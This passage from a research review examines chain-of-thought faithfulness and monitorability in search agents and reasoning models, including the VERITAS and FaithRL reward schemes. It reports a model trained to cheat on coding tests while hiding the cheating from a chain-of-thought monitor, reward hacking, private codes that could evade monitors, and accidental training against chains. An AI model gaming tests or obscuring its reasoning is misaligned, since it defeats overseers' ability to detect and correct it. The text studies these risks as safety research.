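Abbas and colleagues also compared other checks with their labels. Checks that removed passages distinguished the two kinds of claim only weakly, with AUCs of 0.54–0.67 when they removed one passage at a time. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removal measures how much a passage contributes to the probability of a claim, which can be small even when the claim came from that passage.

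An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer. But the altered passages contradicted the remembered numbers, so a good entailment model should have detected the mismatch. Its failure probably has more to do with how well it processes numbers. The post-rationalisation explanation does hold for unaltered passages, because when a passage agrees with the answering model's memory, even a perfect entailment model can't identify which one the claim came from.

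### When documents contradict memory

Larger and newer models follow false documents readily, at least when the document is short and clear. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions and supplied a single false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director of a film. In a second condition, the model first gave its own answer and then saw the false sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

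| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Models that had already answered were less likely to give the document's false answer when the fact was well known. Claude gave the false answer to 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of questions about popular ones. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time.

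Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document over their own memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their memory about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the documents explain the difference. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, which left clues of the change, whereas Xie and colleagues used newly written, consistent passages. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't compare the two kinds of document directly.

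In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Contradictions lowered accuracy even when the prompt stated whether to use the passage or the model's own knowledge. When GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its beliefs. When it was told to use only its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. So a model can draw on both sources even when its instructions rule one out.

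These results limit what an altered-evidence test can show about an ordinary RAG answer. Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time under one prompt and 7.6% under another, with the same facts in its memory. The test measures whether the model follows the evidence or its memory under a particular prompt when the two disagree. In most real uses they agree, and the answer could come from either.

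### Separating the documents, the reasoning and memory

Liu and colleagues didn't alter documents or reasoning to see whether the answers changed, but CRAFT's format would make such a test fairly easy. If we changed Vall's birthplace in document 5 to Turku, Finland, and the model answered "Finland", the document must have influenced the answer. The written reasoning might still have played no part, because the documents belong to q in the causal graph and can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning field.

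To test whether the answer follows the written reasoning, we would have to edit the reasoning field too. Suppose the model learned in training that the answer to a real question is "Norway". We could put "Finland" in every relevant document and "Denmark" in the reasoning field, then let the model fill in only the answer field. If it answered "Denmark", it followed the written reasoning. "Finland" would mean that it followed the documents, and "Norway" that it used what it learned in training. As with planted errors in an ordinary chain of thought, "Denmark" wouldn't prove that the model had needed its reasoning in the original response. But "Finland" or "Norway" would show that it could bypass the reasoning field, even if the original trace had passed all four of CRAFT's checks.

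## Does training on such a format improve the process or only the form?

In CRAFT, the model receives all its documents at the start, whereas a search agent fetches documents as it works. Search-R1, a method for training such agents, divides the output into tagged blocks. The model writes a thinking block, then a search block with a query. A search program returns passages in an information block, and the model thinks again. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer block.

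For the library question, the agent might write that it needs the architect's name, search for it, and read that Ingrid Vall designed the building. It might then write that it needs her birthplace, search again, read that she was born in Bergen, write that Bergen is in Norway, and answer "Norway".

Search-R1 trains the model with an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined what this does to the text before the answer. They score three links in each trace:

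- **Thought to search:** the query follows from the thinking just before it.
- **Evidence to thought:** the thinking after a set of passages uses them and doesn't contradict them.
- **Thought to answer:** the last thinking block supports the answer.

They call all three faithfulness, but a reader can check each link from the text alone, so the scores measure whether the trace is consistent. Their main check for the last link is only whether the words of the answer appear in the last thinking block. If that block said "She was born in Bergen" and the answer was "Norway", the link would fail.

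Accuracy was a poor guide to these scores. On Natural Questions, another search agent, DeSA-7B, answered 46.8% of questions correctly, almost as many as Search-R1 (48.0%). But only 25.5% of DeSA-7B's thinking blocks passed the evidence-to-thought check, compared with 68.5% of Search-R1's.

### What a format reward did

One version of Search-R1 also earned a reward for following the required layout. The table compares it with the original and with versions that Zhou and colleagues trained using a method they call VERITAS, which rewards the links themselves. All started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are averages over seven sets of questions:

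| What training rewarded | Exact match | Thought to search | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.431 | 0.846 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Right answers and format | 0.436 | 0.764 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Right answers and evidence-to-thought link | 0.447 | 0.842 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Right answers and thought-to-answer link | 0.439 | 0.860 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Right answers and both links | 0.445 | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

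With the format reward, accuracy hardly changed, but the thought-to-answer score fell sharply. Zhou and colleagues found the cause in the transcripts. After receiving passages, the model often wrote nothing about them. It instead stated what it needed to find out, for example who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and searched again. It tended to continue until it reached the search limit and had to answer. In the library example, the model would receive the passage about Bergen, write "I need to find out where the architect was born", and then answer "Norway".

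A format reward depends only on the tags, not the text between them, so it does nothing to discourage such empty blocks. It is less clear why it would encourage them, and some other difference between the two models' training runs may have contributed. CRAFT rewards consistent traces as well as correct formatting, and its consistency scores rose.

The collapse also matters for faithfulness. The passages are still in the input when the model writes its answer, so it can take "Norway" directly from one of them. If the last thinking block contains only a question, it can't show how the model got from the passages to the answer. But the thinking may still have affected the answer indirectly, because it comes before the query, which determines the passages the model sees. "I need to find out where the architect was born" could accurately describe why the model searched, even though it leaves out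 how the model used the results.

### Rewarding the links

VERITAS adds small amounts to the reward for the links:

reward = exact match + 0.05 · (evidence to thought) + 0.02 · (thought to answer)

Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts on the evidence-to-thought link, because a large judge model would have been too slow to use during training. On 100 examples, the reward model agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time. The reward omits the thought-to-search link, which already scored well. Giving the reward more weight made the answers worse.

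Rewarding only the evidence-to-thought link gave the best accuracy, 0.447. Three further runs gave 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the small gain over the original Search-R1 probably isn't due to chance. The link score rose from 0.608 to 0.697, but unevenly. It rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several documents.

The reward model used to train the VERITAS agents also scored them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues argue that their evaluation avoids this circularity because a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the existing agents, but that judge didn't score the VERITAS agents. The check against human labels doesn't rule out circularity either, because it used traces from the ordinary Search-R1, which wasn't trained with the reward model. Some of the gain could therefore come from the agents learning to write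 in a way that this reward model scores highly.

The thought-to-answer score is better evidence that the traces improved. It rose from 0.808 to 0.869 when training rewarded only the evidence-to-thought link, slightly more than when training rewarded the thought-to-answer link. So the traces changed in ways the reward model wasn't scoring. However, copying more of each passage into the thinking blocks could raise both scores, because the passages often contain the answer.

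The timing of the link rewards also mattered. In the runs above, Zhou and colleagues rewarded only right answers during the first pass through the training data, then gradually introduced the link rewards. When they rewarded the evidence-to-thought link from the start, the link score reached 0.766, but exact match was 0.433 instead of 0.447. They interpret this as reward hacking, with the model concentrating on the link score too early and exploring fewer ways of finding answers.

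That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it. An accuracy of 0.433 is no worse than the original Search-R1's. More than half of the gap between the two schedules comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, rewarding the link from the start raised the link's score from 0.354 to 0.595 and slightly improved accuracy. The early reward may have produced better-grounded traces while somewhat lowering accuracy, or it may have produced traces that only scored better on the reward model. Telling which would require scoring the traces with an independent judge.

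None of these experiments changed a thinking block to see whether the answer would change too. The agents could have learned to summarise each passage accurately and still take their answers directly from the passages.

### Rewarding individual steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of the reasoning instead of each link. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on the evidence that a benchmark lists as necessary for the question. If a response scores better than the model's other attempts at the question, training reinforces only its supported steps. If it scores worse, training penalises only its unsupported steps.

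The model can also answer "I don't know". If it initially gets a share x of questions right and makes up answers to a share y, a right answer scores y, a mistaken refusal scores 0, and a made-up answer scores −x. If those shares are 60% and 15%, the scores are +0.15, 0 and −0.60, so a guess has a positive average score only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

During training with FaithRL, Qwen2.5-7B's share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It did not rise meaningfully with two methods that rewarded only outcomes. FaithRL produced about as many right answers as standard reinforcement learning (82.4% against 82.8%) and about half as many made-up ones (7.3% against 14.4%).

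Most of the reduction in made-up answers seems to come from the outcome reward, which penalizes guessing. That reward alone lowered the rate to 8.8%. The step checks alone lowered it only to 12.0%, and accuracy fell to 77.8%.

Gui and colleagues also tested the model on GSM8K word problems, which it hadn't trained on. A language model compared its sentences with reference solutions. In correct answers, 68.3% of the steps were supported, compared with 52.3% after standard training. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to satisfy the verifier on one kind of question. But "faithful" again means supported by evidence, so a post-hoc rationalisation could still count as faithful.

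### The case for leaving the chain unrewarded

VERITAS and FaithRL reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Some developers try to avoid this because they want to use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. They care about monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the chain what the model is doing or will do. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a chain can omit some causes of an answer and still give a monitor useful evidence.

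The best-known warning is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that training a model against a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought can teach it to keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to see.

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that passed a set of visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its chain of thought. They selected a version that was good at hiding its cheating. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, meaning its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a monitor detected only 1.4% of these cases.

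The reward in VERITAS is less adversarial, but it could have a similar side effect. Suppose a search agent remembers that Vall was Norwegian and ignores the passages. If it writes "I already know this, so I don't need the passages", it will probably fail the evidence-to-thought check. If it writes a neat summary of the passage about Bergen, it will pass. The reward favours the summary in both cases, whether or not the model used the passage. (The example is invented, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test for this.)

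The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends that developers avoid training chains to "look nice", other things being equal. Its issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, does not go as far as recommending that developers publish their models' internal chains, because publication could create pressure to tidy them up. But the Forum acknowledges that process supervision, which rewards good intermediate steps, may make models safer and may require training the chain. It says this may still prove to be the right choice, even if it makes chains less useful for monitoring.

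In early experiments with grade-school mathematics, process supervision, which trains a model on worked steps, led to fewer correct answers reached through flawed solutions. This benefit matters most when people will use the reasoning itself, for example to check a research summary against its sources. But a process reward would usually discourage the kind of writing that a developer most needs to see to detect deception.

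### Chains graded by accident

Developers can reward chains of thought by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had done so during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The language models that help set the reward had been able to read the chains. A new automated system found the problem. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading chains.

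OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main pieces of evidence: graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the chain, and scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

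Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, but described how both checks could miss damage. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model wrote about wanting power, and the grader lowered the reward. That is only 15 attempts per million, too few to change the average reward noticeably. But the training run was so large that the model might still learn to stop writing such things. Its monitorability score could stay the same, because the tests measure other behaviour. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3%.

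Anthropic has made similar mistakes. A technical error exposed chains of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error affected fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

These incidents provide little evidence about faithfulness, because the tests measured whether monitors could still detect certain behaviour from the chains, not whether the answers depended on the written steps. Redwood Research also points out that hiding the chain from the grader may not be enough. A model that learns to produce inoffensive outputs may begin to write inoffensive chains too, and a new model can pick up the habits of older models by training on their text.

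### When outcome rewards help

Training that rewards only outcomes can also make chains more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting. They planted hints, and a monitor tried to tell from each chain whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears. If those shares are 80% and 90%, the score is 0.72.

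In the first 300 training steps, the scores improved by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best result in that period. Over the next 500 steps, the scores changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar early rise and plateau in how often Claude mentioned hints. Training that included instruction-following tasks helped most. Training Qwen3-4B only on science questions made its chains less informative on some tests. Monitorability did not reliably improve with accuracy.

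Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. As monitorability rose, both the chain and the answer tended to draw more on the prompt, while the answer drew less on the chain. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. A model might mention the hint more often because it attends more closely to the prompt, and still take its answer directly from the prompt.

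Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model uses, though. The researchers got a more encouraging result from a more direct test, in which they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the versions with more informative chains were usually also the ones whose answers followed the altered conclusion. The relation was less consistent for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. By contrast, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that outcome rewards reduced the chain's causal importance on 19 of 40 tasks. Outcome rewards can evidently either increase or decrease the chain's effect on the answer.

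The effect may also depend on whether the reward measures what the developer intended. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a remedy for cases where it doesn't. After a first training run, a language model looks at high- and low-scoring outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. A second run starts from the original model and adds this description to the prompt when the model generates responses. The model then trains on those responses with the description removed from the prompt, so that it learns to state the real objective in its chain of thought without being told it.

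### Rewarding chains for being informative

Anwar and colleagues reward the chain without using a judge of its content. They want a model's answer a to be easier to predict from its own chain c than from other chains for the same question q. The model writes n chains and answers, and each pair i earns

reward_i = (1/|a_i|) · [ln p(a_i | q, c_i) − ln((1/n) · Σ_k p(a_i | q, c_k))]

where |a_i| is the length of the answer in tokens and the sum runs over all n chains. Averaged over many pairs, this estimates I(a; c | q), the information that the chain gives about the answer beyond what the question already gives.

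Suppose a model writes four chains for the courier question. Three round up to 4 kg and lead to £17, and one charges by exact weight and leads to £15.80. The probability of "£15.80" is 0.9 after its own chain and 0.02 after each of the others, which averages 0.24. Treating the answer as a single token, the reward is ln(0.9/0.24), or about 1.3. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be 0. (The numbers are invented.)

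This comes much closer to a test of faithfulness than the VERITAS scores do, because swapping chains is an intervention. A model that ignores its chain can't earn the reward. But a chain could earn it by stating the answer without giving the real reasons for it. And if all four chains rounded up, they would all earn 0, even if the model had relied on each one.

A model could also cheat by inventing a private code, such as writing about apples whenever it was about to answer £17. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if its answers after a given chain differ too much from those the original model would give. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed that monitoring requires the chain and output to share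 information, but that this is not sufficient because a monitor may fail to extract it.

Applying the method to the model that hid its cheating cut the share of cheating solutions from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor detected 37.4% of the remaining cases, up from 1.4%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for drift, the monitor detected 54.5%, but its false-alarm rate was 20.1%.

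The researchers then gave the new model's chains to the old model, and found that most of the improvement in the code came from the chains. The old model could already write correct programs when it had a suitable chain, which is good evidence that the chain's content affected its code. The result also means that training mainly replaced cheating chains with honest attempts, rather than just making the model describe its cheating more openly.

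They tested the causal link more generally by looking for "consequential" passages. They had the model continue from successive points in a chain and checked whether adding a passage changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. The table compares models before and after the training:

| Model and task | Chains with a consequential passage | Average sentences per chain |
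|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15.0% → 18.0% | 33 → 61 |
| The same, with a cue favouring one answer | 24.0% → 32.0% | 35 → 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | 41.9% → 45.5% | 71 → 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained to write short chains, science questions | 37.4% → 41.9% | 24 → 35 |

Every figure rose, but each increase is small enough to be due to chance. The chains also became much longer, and a longer chain is more likely to include a passage that affects the answer. The share of passages that affected the answer rose only in the model trained to write short chains, from 26.4% to 30.7%. In the other three cases, most of the added text had little measurable effect on the answer.
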